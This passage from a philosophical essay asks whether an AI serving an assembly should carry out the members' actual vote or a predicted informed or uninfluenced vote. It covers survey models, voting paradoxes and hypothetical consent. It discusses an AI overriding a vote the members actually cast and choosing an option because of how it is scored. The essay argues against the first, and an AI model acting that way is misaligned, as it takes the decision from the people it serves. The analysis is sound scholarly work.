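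The 2004 proposal uses these measures to limit what the AI does. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that humanity's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecake. It should be easier for distant selves to veto an action than to order one. If the volition is too chaotic to predict, the AI should call a programmer or shut down safely.

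The flood barrier is a short-distance case. If the members would drop the barrier as soon as they understood the fault, the AI needs no theory of moral growth to say what they would want. An AI that instead predicted how they would vote if they were also more patient and more generous would be much harder to defend as serving them. Yudkowsky himself advises people not to extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter between humans, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky thinks different precautions suit a superintelligent AI, but an assembly would have good reason to apply the rule for humans to its own AI.

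He wrote that he might scrap the whole scheme within a year. The scheme describes a goal without explaining how to compute it, but political scientists already have a method for the "knew more" part.

### Modelling an informed public

Political scientists became interested in informed opinion because surveys kept showing how little most people know about politics. Althaus reports that in a large American election survey in 1992, nearly nine in ten respondents could identify Dan Quayle as vice president, but only a quarter could identify the Speaker of the House, and 57 per cent knew that the Republicans were the more conservative party.

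This ignorance would matter less if people's errors cancelled out. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that a large group can be very reliable even if each member does only slightly better than a coin flip, provided their errors are independent. The political scientist Larry Bartels points out in *The Irrational Electorate* that voters' errors are not independent, since millions of people can misunderstand the same fact or see the same campaign advertisement. Knowledge is also uneven, and Althaus argues that polls can reflect the wishes of better-informed groups more accurately as a result.

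To estimate what an informed public would want, researchers typically go through four steps:

1. They ask a sample of people about their political preferences and record characteristics such as age, income and education. They also set a short quiz on politics, with questions about who holds which office or what the parties stand for.
2. They fit a regression, an equation that estimates how likely a person is to hold a given preference from the person's quiz score and other characteristics.
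3. They raise everyone's quiz score to the maximum, leave everything else unchanged, and use the equation to predict each person's preference again.
4. They average the new predictions and compare the result with what people actually said. The difference is called an *information effect*.

A simple version of the equation is

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *a* + *bk* + *cx* + *dkx*.

Here *p* is the probability that a person supports the barrier, *k* is 1 if the person is informed and 0 if not, and *x* is 1 for members of one demographic group and 0 for the other. The numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* come from the survey. The last term allows knowledge to affect the two groups differently. The economist Bryan Caplan gives an example in *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*: knowledge might make rich people favour markets more and poor people favour government more.

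In an invented poll of 100 residents on the flood barrier, 60 belong to group X and 40 to group Y. In group X, 20 are informed, and in group Y, 30 are.

| Group | Knowledge | Residents | Share for the barrier | Supporters now | Supporters if all were informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Informed | 20 | 70% | 14 | 14 |
| X | Uninformed | 40 | 40% | 16 | 28 |
| Y | Informed | 30 | 40% | 12 | 12 |
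| Y | Uninformed | 10 | 30% | 3 | 4 |
| All | | 100 | | 45 | 58 |

Fitting the equation to this poll gives *a* = −0.85, *b* = 0.44, *c* = 0.44 and *d* = 0.81. For an uninformed member of X, the right-hand side is *a* + *c* = −0.41, or a probability of 40 per cent. Changing *k* from 0 to 1 adds *b* + *d* = 1.25, which raises the probability to 70 per cent. In effect, the method gives the 40 uninformed members of X the views of X's informed members, and does the same within Y. Support rises from 45 to 58, so the barrier wins instead of losing.

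Ignoring the uninformed residents would give a different figure. Of the 50 informed residents, 26 support the barrier, or 52 per cent. But 30 of those 50 belong to Y, which makes up only 40 per cent of the town, so this figure gives Y too much weight. The regression weights each group by its true share of the town, which is the main reason Ahlstrom-Vij prefers modelling to screening out people who know little.

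### Results from real elections

In *Uninformed votes* (1996), Bartels applied this approach to surveys from the six American presidential elections between 1972 and 1992. On average, a voter's actual probability of choosing a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from the model's estimate for the same voter if fully informed. Many, but not all, of these differences cancelled out across the electorate. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates did almost two points better. Bartels later wrote that the gap in the overall vote averaged three points. That is enough to swing a close election, though the winner under the model was the same in all six.

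Althaus found larger effects on policy questions. According to Ahlstrom-Vij, when Althaus modelled everyone as fully informed, collective opinion shifted by an average of 6.5 points and individual opinion by 12.8 points. The correction changed the apparent collective preference on nearly half of the governance questions. The modelled public was less conservative on social and environmental questions but more conservative about the proper limits of government.

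Studies elsewhere also show mixed political effects. Models of six Canadian elections suggest that informed voters would probably have changed the outcome of one. Models of six Swedish elections suggest they would have changed the outcome of two, with parties on the right gaining an average of 2.7 points. This makes it harder to dismiss the method as a way of giving one side more votes.

The best-known recent case is the United Kingdom's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, in which 51.9 per cent voted to leave. Politicians on both sides appealed to "the will of the people". Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen argue that the will of the people consists of the preferences people would have reported if they had been informed. They estimated it from a 2017 survey that included six knowledge questions and had usable responses from 2,067 people, about 26 per cent of whom counted as fully informed.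 They reweighted the data to make the informed and uninformed groups more alike in gender, age, income and education, and then modelled how everyone would have voted with full information.

Leave lost in both models. Its share of the vote fell to 42.2 per cent in the model that held party loyalty constant, and to 41.3 per cent in the model that let party loyalty vary with knowledge. The second model allowed for this because learning what parties stand for can change which party a person supports.

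However, the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. In an earlier analysis of the same survey, Ahlstrom-Vij found that full information raised Remain support by 5.1 points, from 49.4 to 54.5 per cent. The rise was 6.3 points when he left out party identity and union membership, and only 2.5 points when he controlled for authoritarian attitudes. Ahlstrom-Vij's *Political Knowledge* (2023) used a different survey, from 2019, and found a rise of 4.3 points. Every estimate shows a shift towards Remain, but the largest, 10.6 points in the study with Allen, is more than four times the smallest.

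Some of the 10.6 points may have nothing to do with knowledge. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen compared their modelled vote with the actual national result, and people in the survey may have voted differently from the electorate. The interviews also measured what people knew a year after the referendum. It seems reasonable to conclude that more knowledge would have helped Remain, but not that 58.7 per cent of an informed public would have voted for it.

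"Fully informed" also means much less here than it does for Harsanyi. It means a top score on a short quiz about politics in general, not knowledge of what leaving the European Union would involve. Ahlstrom-Vij defends such quizzes by comparing them to medical tests. Nobody needs to know that the House of Commons has more than 100 members to vote well, but people who follow politics usually know it, so the answer is a useful sign of wider knowledge. This is a fair defence of the quiz as a measure of general political knowledge, but it doesn't help with a question about one particular barrier, since a resident could get a top score without ever having heard of the fault.

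### Modelled democracy

Ahlstrom-Vij proposes using these models to decide elections, a system he calls *modelled democracy*. Everyone would still have the right to take part, but instead of only marking a ballot, people would give an interview about their political preferences and answer knowledge questions. Officials would then model how each person would have voted if fully informed, and decide the election by the average of those predictions. If several models were reasonable, they could average the results. He calls the proposal radical, controversial and incomplete, and presents his case as a reason to investigate it further, not to adopt it.

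Part of the case is about legitimacy. The philosopher David Estlund holds that a political arrangement is legitimate only if nobody has a reasonable objection to it. He argues that John Stuart Mill's plan to give educated people extra votes fails this test because educated people may share biases that come from being wealthy or white, so someone could reasonably doubt that they would rule better.

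Modelled democracy doesn't take away anyone's right to participate, and Ahlstrom-Vij argues that it avoids Estlund's objection by comparing people with others like them. The model uses the views of informed people with similar incomes and backgrounds to estimate what a poor resident would think if informed. In the residents' poll, it assigns X's uninformed members the 70 per cent support found among X's informed members, not the 40 per cent found among Y's. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen add that going by stated preferences already favours privileged people, because they tend to know more and so find it easier to express what they really want.

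Ahlstrom-Vij also considers whether it is paternalistic to tell people that they don't want what they say they want. He replies that objections to paternalism are strongest when a choice affects only the person making it, as with wearing a seat belt, whereas votes affect everyone. He also considers the objection that such a system would no longer involve voting, and answers that voting is valuable mainly because it makes governments follow people's preferences, so replacing it with a better way of doing this would be no loss. Whether anyone would have a duty to accept a modelled result is a separate dispute.

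He takes more seriously the worry that people would feel ignored. Suppose a protest movement wins a referendum on its demands and the model then reverses the result. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks the long interviews would help, because research on why people obey the law suggests that they can accept decisions they dislike if they feel heard. This seems optimistic, because losing after a fair hearing is different from being in the majority and losing because a model changed the count. In the residents' poll, 55 of 100 people don't support the barrier, and officials would have to tell them that 58 per cent of the town does.

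The method also needs many people. Ahlstrom-Vij's referendum model estimates 67 parameters, and a common rule of thumb is to have at least ten observations for each. He would not use a model that complex for an electorate of fewer than 1,000. An assembly of 100 members is therefore too small, so its AI would have to model the town's residents instead or find another way to predict the members' informed vote.

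### Would the uninformed come to think like the informed?

The calculation that turned 45 supporters into 58 assumes that uninformed people, if they learned more, would think like informed people with the same recorded characteristics. This assumption could be wrong even if every figure in the survey is accurate.

Suppose that the 20 informed members of X all live on the riverbank and read up on the barrier because floods threaten their homes. The 40 uninformed members live uphill and have never needed to learn about it. Living by the river then explains both why the informed members know about the barrier and why they support it. If only 40 per cent of the uphill residents would support the barrier after learning everything, and group Y behaves as the model predicts, informed support is 14 + 16 + 12 + 4 = 46 and the barrier loses.

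Caplan raises the similar possibility that preferences can lead people to acquire knowledge. People who know a lot about reptiles buy more of them, but probably because they already liked reptiles. Caplan expects this to matter less in politics than in shopping, since few people study international trade for fun. That is plausible for trade policy but less so for a local flood barrier, where the people with the most at stake have the best reason to study the plans.

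The result can hold even if the assumption is only partly true. If knowledge causes only a fraction *f* of the difference between informed and uninformed residents in each group, informed support is 45 + 13*f* per cent. The barrier has a majority when *f* is greater than 5/13, or about 38 per cent. Real elections are often closer than this example, but many of the estimated effects are also smaller than 13 points.

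In the referendum models, controlling for one extra characteristic, authoritarian attitudes, cut the estimated effect of knowledge from 5.1 points to 2.5. Perhaps the original estimate included differences that were really due to those attitudes. Ahlstrom-Vij prefers a different explanation, that learning about politics early in life affects whether an authoritarian disposition develops into political views. In that case, controlling for the attitudes would remove part of the effect of knowledge. Both explanations fit the numbers, and choosing between them requires evidence about whether the knowledge or the attitudes came first.

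People who do well on political quizzes also tend to have stronger verbal skills, which affect how well people use new information. If these skills explain some of the difference in opinion between informed and uninformed people, giving everyone the facts would not be enough to make the uninformed think like the informed. They would also need to reason with those facts in the same way, which requires Yudkowsky's "thought faster" as well as "knew more".

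People with high scores can also be wrong about the facts that matter. In a 1988 survey, most strong Democrats said that inflation had got worse under Ronald Reagan, a Republican, although it had fallen from 13.5 per cent in 1980 to 4.1 per cent. Bartels notes that people who are generally well informed are often the most prone to such errors. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that even if political knowledge makes people dogmatic, dogmatism can protect them from misinformation. But it can also lead them to reject accurate information about the other party. A model that raises everyone's score could spread the partisan errors of informed people along with their knowledge.

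Estlund suggests, more generally, that some unknown characteristic might go along with being informed and bias the result. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that if critics can name the characteristic, researchers should add it to the model, and that if they can't, they are demanding a certainty that no existing electoral system could provide. But critics can have good evidence of a bias without being able to measure its source. A drop from 5.1 to 2.5 points after adding one attitude to the model is a stronger reason than the bare possibility of error to suspect that other missing characteristics matter too.

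To rely on the figure of 58, the assembly's designers would need evidence that knowledge causes at least 38 per cent of the difference between informed and uninformed residents. A survey that questions each person once can't provide that evidence, so the designers would have to question some of the uninformed members of X, teach them about the barrier, and then question them again.

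## The case that a group has no will apart from its procedures

Even if the designers knew what every resident would think once informed, they would still have to turn those opinions into one decision. If the only options were a barrier and grants, they could count how many residents preferred each. With three or more options, the same opinions can produce different winners under different voting rules. Some political theorists conclude that a group has no will until a procedure produces one. They developed this argument about ordinary elections, but it would also apply to a hypothetical vote.

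### One set of voters, two winners

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, give an example with seven voters and three options:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 1 | c | b | a |

In a *plurality* vote, each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins. Here *a* wins with four votes, against two for *b* and one for *c*. The *Borda count*, an eighteenth-century French proposal, uses the whole ranking. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none:

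a: 4 × 2 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 0 = 8

b: 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 9

c: 4 × 0 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4

Now *b* wins, although nobody has changed their mind. Both results are defensible, because four of the seven voters rank *a* first, but the other three rank it last, and nobody ranks *b* last.

Condorcet proposed comparing the options in pairs and choosing the one that beats each of the others. That would be *a* in this example, by four votes to three each time. But sometimes no option beats all the others. Suppose the assembly adds a third option, dredging the river, and its 100 members rank the options like this:

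- 34 members prefer the barrier to grants, and grants to dredging.
- 33 members prefer grants to dredging, and dredging to the barrier.
- 33 members prefer dredging to the barrier, and the barrier to grants.

The barrier beats grants by 67 to 33, grants beat dredging by 67 to 33, and dredging beats the barrier by 66 to 34. Each member has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a *Condorcet cycle*. Requiring larger majorities doesn't rule this out. Ingham (2018) shows in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory* that if a fraction *r* of voters must agree before the group counts as preferring one option to another, cycles are possible once there are at least 1/(1 − *r*) options. With a three-quarters threshold, four options are enough.

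The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty extends well beyond these rules. No rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet all of the following conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group's ranking is consistent, so if it puts *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*, it also puts *x* above *z*.
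- If everyone prefers *x* to *y*, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person always gets their way.

Comparing options in pairs breaks the consistency condition, as the assembly's cycle shows. The Borda count breaks the fourth condition, usually called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker used this to argue against populism, by which he meant the view that democratic decisions should express the will of the people. *Can Populism Be Defended?* (Dowding, 2006) explains that when Riker called voting results arbitrary, he meant that they cannot reflect the true structure of people's preferences, not that they are random. His reason was that different rules can give different results and nothing shows which rule is correct. In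 a passage quoted in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (Ingham, 2013), Riker writes that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty". He still valued elections because they let people remove bad officials, which doesn't require a popular will.

### Who writes the options

A cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of voting. Suppose the chair puts the barrier against grants, and then the winner against dredging. The barrier wins the first vote and loses the second, so the assembly dredges the river. If the chair starts with grants against dredging, the barrier wins, and if the chair starts with dredging against the barrier, grants win. In each case, the option introduced last wins. Mackie points out in *Democracy Defended* (2003), using a similar example, that the members may not notice, because they have voted on all three options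 and seen a clear majority for the result.

Members who do notice can vote tactically. If the vote on the barrier and grants comes first, the 34 members who like dredging least can see that dredging will win the second vote. They can prevent this by voting for grants in the first round, although they prefer the barrier. Grants then beat the barrier by 67 to 33 and go on to beat dredging. Anyone reading the record would think that two-thirds of members preferred grants to the barrier, when the opposite was true.

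Riker argued that because such tactics are possible, nobody can be sure whether a given result reflects sincere preferences or manipulation. He was answering a more modest populist, who accepts that different rules can produce different winners but treats the winner under an agreed rule as the will of the people.

Adding options that have no chance of winning can also change the result. Dowding shows this by extending an example of Mackie's. Five people from a business school and four teetotal theologians choose one drink for a reception by Borda count. With six drinks to choose from, coffee beats beer by 40 points to 25, because the theologians put beer last. The organiser, who wants alcohol, then has the caterer add wine, gin, whisky and vodka. The business school ranks all four above coffee, and the theologians rank all four below beer. Beer now beats coffee by 61 to 56, though nobody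 has changed how they rank the two against each other.

Mackie had used the shorter list to defend the Borda count, which takes account of how low the theologians rank beer. Dowding's longer list shows that such rankings are an unreliable measure of strong feeling. The theologians still won't drink beer, but each gives it four points only because the longer list has four worse drinks below it.

How people vote matters too. Revel and Pénigaud point out that a secret ballot protects voters from pressure, while an open vote makes them answerable for their choices, and the two can produce different results. Suppose 52 members would back the barrier in an open vote, three of them only because their constituents were watching. In a secret ballot the barrier would get 49 votes and might lose. Members of an assembly are supposed to answer to their constituents, so the secret ballot is not necessarily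 more genuine.

Someone also has to write the question. Citizens' assemblies, which bring together a cross-section of the public to discuss an issue and make recommendations, usually take their questions from their sponsors. Revel and Pénigaud consider this the assemblies' major weakness. Deliberative polls also give participants a fixed set of options. If the organisers ask people to choose between a barrier and grants, they won't learn whether people would rather stop building houses on the flood plain.

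### Politicians who help to form the groups they speak for

Arrow and Riker take each voter's ranking as given and ask how to combine them. *Constructivist* theorists of representation doubt that even the rankings exist independently of politics. They think that politicians and others help form people's interests and identities by claiming to represent them.

Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, argues that anyone who claims to speak for a constituency also portrays it in a particular way. A candidate might describe a town as a neglected riverside community left to defend itself against floods, or as a group of taxpayers tired of expensive projects. The residents may come to see themselves as the candidate describes them. Saward therefore holds that representatives have to attribute interests to a constituency more than they can discover them there.

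But politicians can't create whatever constituency they like. Saward argues that their claims have to draw on ideas people already recognise, and that people can always reject those claims. In the 2005 British general election, the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed the public as deeply concerned about immigration, but in Saward's view the voting did not support this.

Researchers who expect governments to respond to what citizens want also find that citizens' preferences depend on context. Disch (2011) considers this problem in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*. As Fossen puts it in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, if politicians shape voters' preferences, those preferences cannot be an independent standard for judging what the politicians do.

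Removing the AI doesn't solve this problem, because party leaders, campaigners and newspapers would still influence the members. Defenders of the no-AI target can accept this, since they only wanted to exclude the AI's influence, but they can't also claim that the target reflects a will nobody shaped.

Fossen's distinction between representing someone and representing them *as* something limits the constructivist argument. A lawyer represents a client in court, and may also represent the client *as* an innocent bystander. The client exists before the lawyer says anything, even though the lawyer creates the description. Similarly, elderly people exist before a party describes them as a constituency with shared interests, even if they only begin to think of themselves that way afterwards. An AI's designers can therefore still list the people whose votes count, but they can't treat those people's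 interests as equally fixed. This is a greater problem for anyone who defends the informed target as a way of serving people's real interests.

### Compasses and binding decisions

Revel and Pénigaud apply the sceptical argument to software meant to find out what a group thinks. Such software needs a rule for deciding which statements represent the group, and different tools use different rules. Some look for "bridging" statements, which appeal to people who otherwise disagree. In one of their examples, 80 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans approve of a first statement, and 30 per cent of Democrats and 35 per cent of Republicans approve of a second. A bridging rule favours the second, because its support in the less enthusiastic party is higher. But if the parties are the same size, the first has 45 per cent support overall and the second only 32.5 per cent.

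The Habermas Machine picks the statement that wins a simulated election. Generative Social Choice produces several statements, so that any large enough group of like-minded people has one that represents it. These systems could give different answers about what the group thinks even if they all predicted people's opinions perfectly.

Revel and Pénigaud conclude that the collective will is indeterminate, and that anyone can offer at most a "reasonable representation" of it. Such a representation responds to real changes in opinion but may be wrong. They compare it to a compass, which shows a direction without prescribing a route. People could use AI summaries to find unexpected common ground or reconsider their own views, but a government should not treat a summary as a binding decision.

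Revel and Pénigaud think this gap between a group and any account of its will protects the group's freedom. If supporters of one account could claim that it perfectly embodied the people's will, they could silence opponents in the name of a will that the opponents supposedly share. Their example of what to avoid is Multivac, a computer in Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise* that briefly interviews a single voter and then decides who will run the country.

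However, indeterminacy alone doesn't show that AI summaries shouldn't be binding. Election results also depend on the choice of voting rule, yet they are binding. Revel and Pénigaud raise this difficulty and answer it by pointing to further differences, such as voters' ability to understand how an election counts their votes and to hold officials responsible afterwards. These are arguments about authority, and they would apply even if every voting rule gave the same result.

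### How often the rules disagree

Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, replies to Riker that serious cycles are rare. Mackie points out that for many years researchers estimated how common cycles were by assuming that every possible ranking is equally likely, which makes cycles as likely as they can be. If the rankings depart even slightly from that assumption, cycles become less likely as the number of voters grows. Studies of real voters find that cycles are absent or trivial, and that the common voting rules tend to give the same result. According to Mackie's *New dimensions*, Riker eventually conceded that cycles are quite rare unless someone contrives them.

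Mackie also re-examined the historical cases in which politicians had supposedly changed a result by controlling the agenda. He argues that in each case either the manipulation did not happen or the evidence for it is very weak. Dowding calls this historical work the finest part of *Democracy Defended*, though he finds Mackie's theoretical case against Riker less convincing.

These findings are more reassuring for a national electorate than for an assembly of 100. Mackie notes that legislators hold fewer and less varied positions than the public, so majority voting among them could probably lead to a wider range of outcomes. Disputes about dividing a fixed sum of money are especially unstable in theory. Suppose three districts share a relocation fund and any two can outvote the third. However the fund is divided, some pair of districts can gain by voting to take money from the third. Mackie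 reports that some legislatures tend to settle such disputes with a deal that includes nearly everyone, perhaps because their members care about fairness.

Ingham argues that populists can't rely on cycles being rare. Anyone who thinks an election result is legitimate only when it expresses the people's will presumably means this to hold in hypothetical elections too. Ingham imagines an election with well-informed voters, honest candidates and an accurate count, in which majority preferences form a cycle, so that whoever wins, a majority would have preferred someone else. If the people's will is whatever a majority prefers, then by the populist's principle no result could be legitimate, even though nobody has done anything wrong. Ingham thinks this is a reason to reject the principle, however unlikely such an election may be.

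Another reply to Riker, from Coleman and Ferejohn, treats votes as evidence about the common good. Evidence can be imperfect, so on this view it doesn't matter much if two reasonable voting rules sometimes disagree. But Ingham points out that majorities' judgements about the common good can form a cycle, just as their preferences can. An AI that took the common good as its goal would also have a reason to overrule the group whenever it had better evidence, rather than carry out the group's decision.

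### Naming a procedure

The designers can accept most of the sceptics' case and still give the AI a usable target. The target could be the result that these 100 members would have reached in an open vote on a particular motion under the assembly's existing rules, rather than "what the members want". Ingham distinguishes saying that the people prefer one party to another from saying that a voting rule ranks that party higher, and notes that many democratic theorists accept the second kind of statement but reject talk of a popular will. The AI's target requires only the second kind. There may be no answer to what the seven voters want as a group, but they would choose *a* by plurality and *b* by Borda count.

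This also deals with Riker's worry about insincere votes. If 34 members would have voted tactically, their tactical votes are part of the hypothetical result, just as they would be part of an actual one. An assembly's decisions stand whether or not its members voted sincerely. (If the members rely on the AI for most of their information, there may be a separate problem about whether the hypothetical vote has a definite result.)

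Designers who define the target this way can no longer describe it in the most appealing terms, by saying that the AI does what the people want. They can say only that the AI follows the decision a certain procedure would have produced, so they have to explain why that procedure should set the AI's goal.

The assembly's own rules are the obvious choice for the no-AI target, because the members already use them and nobody chose them with this flood in mind. But such rules may let the chair decide the order of voting. Suppose the members' preferences form the cycle described earlier, and the AI can't find out which of the three orders the chair would have used. If it considers them equally likely, each option has a one-third chance of being the correct goal. Suppose also that the AI would score 6 for correctly delivering the barrier or dredging, and 10 for correctly delivering grants. Its expected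 score is then 2 for the barrier, 2 for dredging and about 3.3 for grants. So the AI pays the grants because of how it is scored, although the members' rankings left the choice open. The designers could avoid this by specifying the order in advance, or by having the AI leave things as they are when there is a cycle.

There are no existing rules for the informed target, since no assembly has ever voted with full information. Yudkowsky's proposal to weigh wishes by strength and clarity doesn't settle how much a strong wish of a few people should count against a weak wish of many. The survey models avoid the problem only when there are two options. If they predicted how informed residents would rank a barrier, grants and dredging, someone would still have to choose a rule for combining the rankings.

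## The case that only a decision actually taken has authority

Suppose the designers settle on a voting rule, and the AI knows for certain that the members would have chosen the barrier without the AI's influence. But the members have just voted for grants. A family counting on a grant could reasonably ask why a hypothetical vote should override the one the members cast.

A decision has *authority*, in the sense used here, if people have a duty to go along with it even when they think it is a mistake. Most supporters of democracy think elections and parliamentary votes have authority. Some philosophers argue that a hypothetical vote has none, no matter how accurately anyone can predict its result.

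### Contracts that nobody signed

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known version of this objection in *The Original Position* (1973). He was responding to John Rawls, who had defended two principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them if they did not know their own talents, tastes or ambitions. Dworkin accepted for the sake of argument that they would, but asked why this should matter to people who had never agreed to anything. He wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Someone who signs a real contract, by contrast, has a reason to keep to it even if signing was a mistake.

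Dworkin gives the example of two poker players who discover mid-hand that the deck is one card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other is about to win and refuses. Perhaps the second player would have agreed to throw in such hands if someone had raised the question before the game. Dworkin argues that mentioning this only draws attention to how fair the proposal is. If the second player could show that the proposal was unfair, the imaginary agreement would add nothing to the case for it.

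In another example, a painting's owner would have sold it for $100 on Monday but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. A court could not fairly force the owner to sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Aiming at what the group would have decided without the AI's influence is unfair in the same way if the members have since learned that the barrier will fail.

The informed target avoids this comparison because it relies on the judgment of people who know more than the actual members, not less. It is closer to the poker game. If informed members would choose grants, they would have a reason, such as the fault in the barrier, and anyone can give the actual members that reason directly.

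Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, replies that hypothetical consent can still matter in its own right. A doctor may give an unconscious patient a blood transfusion because the patient would agree to it if awake. The doctor doesn't need to know why the patient would agree, whether from fear of death, trust in doctors or some other reason. But Enoch adds that hypothetical consent can replace actual consent only if it serves the same purpose. A thirsty person, for example, isn't helped by water that would have been in the glass under other circumstances. So whether a hypothetical vote can replace an actual one depends on what actual votes are for.

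### Taking part, objecting and repealing

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) think votes do more than reveal what people want. Votes also give citizens equal standing and control over those who govern them, let them take part in public life and change one another's minds, and give the losers a reason to accept the result.

Lazar and Manuali apply this to language models that predict how people would vote. In one project, researchers trained models on survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to predict individuals' political preferences, so that the models could stand in for those people in collective decisions. Lazar and Manuali accept that such a proxy might follow a citizen's preferences more faithfully than many politicians do. But the proxy works from what the citizen thought when answering the survey, the citizen never meets an opponent who might have changed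 their mind, and no one can develop civic virtue by leaving politics to a machine.

Another argument is that a procedure for settling conflicts has to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. People who lose a majority vote can see how they lost, but if a language model produces the result, they can't inspect how it did so or rule out that someone manipulated the model with carefully written text.

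The complaint about transparency depends on the technology, and it applies less to modelled democracy because officials could publish the regression equation. The complaint about participation would apply even if the prediction were perfect. The assembly's members would still debate and vote, but the AI would carry out a different decision from the one they reached, which may be more insulting than not asking them at all.

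People can also repeal a decision they have taken. If the members regret voting for the barrier, they can vote again. They cannot repeal a vote that never happened, because nothing they do now changes how it would have gone.

### Deferring to a better-informed sample

Deliberative polls seem to offer a compromise, since real people take part in them. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues against letting the participants make binding decisions. She sees the central question as whether the counterfactual or the actual people should rule.

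Supporters say that the participants resemble the public and also deliberate well. Lafont thinks these two merits conflict. Deliberation is meant to change the participants' opinions, and afterwards those opinions often no longer match the public's. This weakens the claim that people should obey the participants because they resemble the public. If people should instead obey them because they judge better, the organisers might get even better judgments by adding foreign experts or leaving out biased citizens. It would also be hard to explain why the uninformed public should vote in elections.

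People outside the sample can't assume that its majority decided as they would have, because the minority heard the same evidence and came to the opposite conclusion. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont says that people defer *blindly* when they have no reason to expect a decision to match the one they would make if informed. She does not think their consent makes this democratic, even if they can withdraw it later. Otherwise, people who handed all power to a dictator would be living in a democracy as long as they could take it back.

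Lafont overstates her case when she says that people have no more reason to expect to agree with the majority of a sample than with the minority. In the invented poll, 58 per cent of residents would support the barrier if informed, so a resident chosen at random would probably agree with the majority. But only 40 per cent of group Y would support it, so members of Y have good reason to expect that they would disagree. The objection applies mainly to the combined result, and is weaker against a forecast of one person's own informed choice, since deferring to that isn't blind in Lafont's sense.

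A defender of deliberative polls could answer that governments have to act on some majority, and that a thoughtful one is better than a thoughtless one. Lafont replies that democracies should make the actual majority more thoughtful. She discusses the philosopher Philip Pettit's proposal to put criminal sentencing under a commission that includes a cross-section of the public, so that politicians cannot exploit a horrific crime to win support for harsher punishments. Lafont points out that a campaign to bring back the death penalty would probably fail in Europe even without such a commission, because most Europeans have already decided against it. A commission that bypassed the public would leave people as easy to manipulate as before.

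Likewise, assembly members who understand flood defences are harder to mislead, but if the assembly's AI ignores their votes, nobody has much reason to teach them. Keren similarly argues in *Science and Informed, Counterfactual, Democratic Consent* that if policy only had to match what an informed public would decide, it would not matter whether people learned their science from Fox News or from *Scientific American*.

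### The patient who cannot consent

Defenders of hypothetical decisions can point out that medicine relies on them. Doctors normally need a patient's informed consent, but some patients cannot give it. As Keren explains, the standard view in medical ethics is the *substituted judgment standard*, under which whoever decides for such a patient should try to make the choice the patient would have made if competent.

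Fishkin, who developed the deliberative poll, compares the public to such a patient. He thinks it is in a sense "incapacitated", because most people lack the information and the opportunity to reach a considered view. In a passage Keren quotes, he describes a choice between "debilitated but actual opinion" and "deliberative and counterfactual opinion". The philosopher Philip Kitcher applies a similar idea to science. He wants research priorities to match what ideal, well-informed democratic discussion would produce, even if nobody ever holds the discussion.

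The medical standard can require doctors to follow a decision that nobody made, even when it is bad for the patient. If an unconscious Jehovah's Witness would certainly have refused a blood transfusion, doctors should not give one, even if they are confident it would be in the patient's best interests. Dworkin also makes an exception for unconscious patients. If a man would have agreed to a transfusion at the time, he loses nothing when the doctor cannot ask him.

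The comparison is strongest for a large public. A doctor can explain a treatment in ten minutes, but nobody can explain every policy to millions of people who each have little reason to study it. If the public can't become informed in time, following what it would think if informed may respect it more than following its reaction to a headline.

To explain why hypothetical consent matters in medicine, Enoch distinguishes two things people value in autonomy. *Non-alienation* means living in line with one's deepest commitments, and *sovereignty* means having the final say. He imagines two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if awake, one because of her religion and the other because he is afraid of needles. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the patient who fears needles, but that treating the religious patient is more troubling because it violates a commitment central to who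 she is. What patients would have wanted can therefore guide a doctor who is trying to respect their commitments.

A hypothetical decision can't replace a person's final say. Enoch imagines asking for the salt at dinner and his daughter refusing to pass it because she is worried about his health. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but it is his food and his decision. His daughter can't respect that decision by doing what he would have decided under other conditions.

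Enoch thinks people care a great deal about sovereignty in politics. A dictator who governed in line with everyone's deepest commitments would still be a dictator. He therefore calls attempts to base political authority on hypothetical consent "hopeless", although he defends hypothetical consent in medicine.

*How nudging upsets autonomy* uses the same distinction to explain what is wrong with even the best nudges. People who are nudged can still live by their commitments and make their own decisions, but the nudge breaks the connection between the two, so that their own decisions are no longer the reason they live by their commitments. An AI that acted on a perfect prediction of a vote would break the same connection.

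### A patient who is awake

The comparison with a patient fits the assembly poorly. The substituted judgment standard applies only when the patient has made no decision, lacks the capacity to make one, and has a surrogate who can know what the patient would have decided. Members who have just voted for grants have made a decision. They may not have known about the fault in the barrier before the vote, but they were still capable of deciding. When Ron asks for the wrong medicine for his pneumonia, the doctor can tell him which one works.

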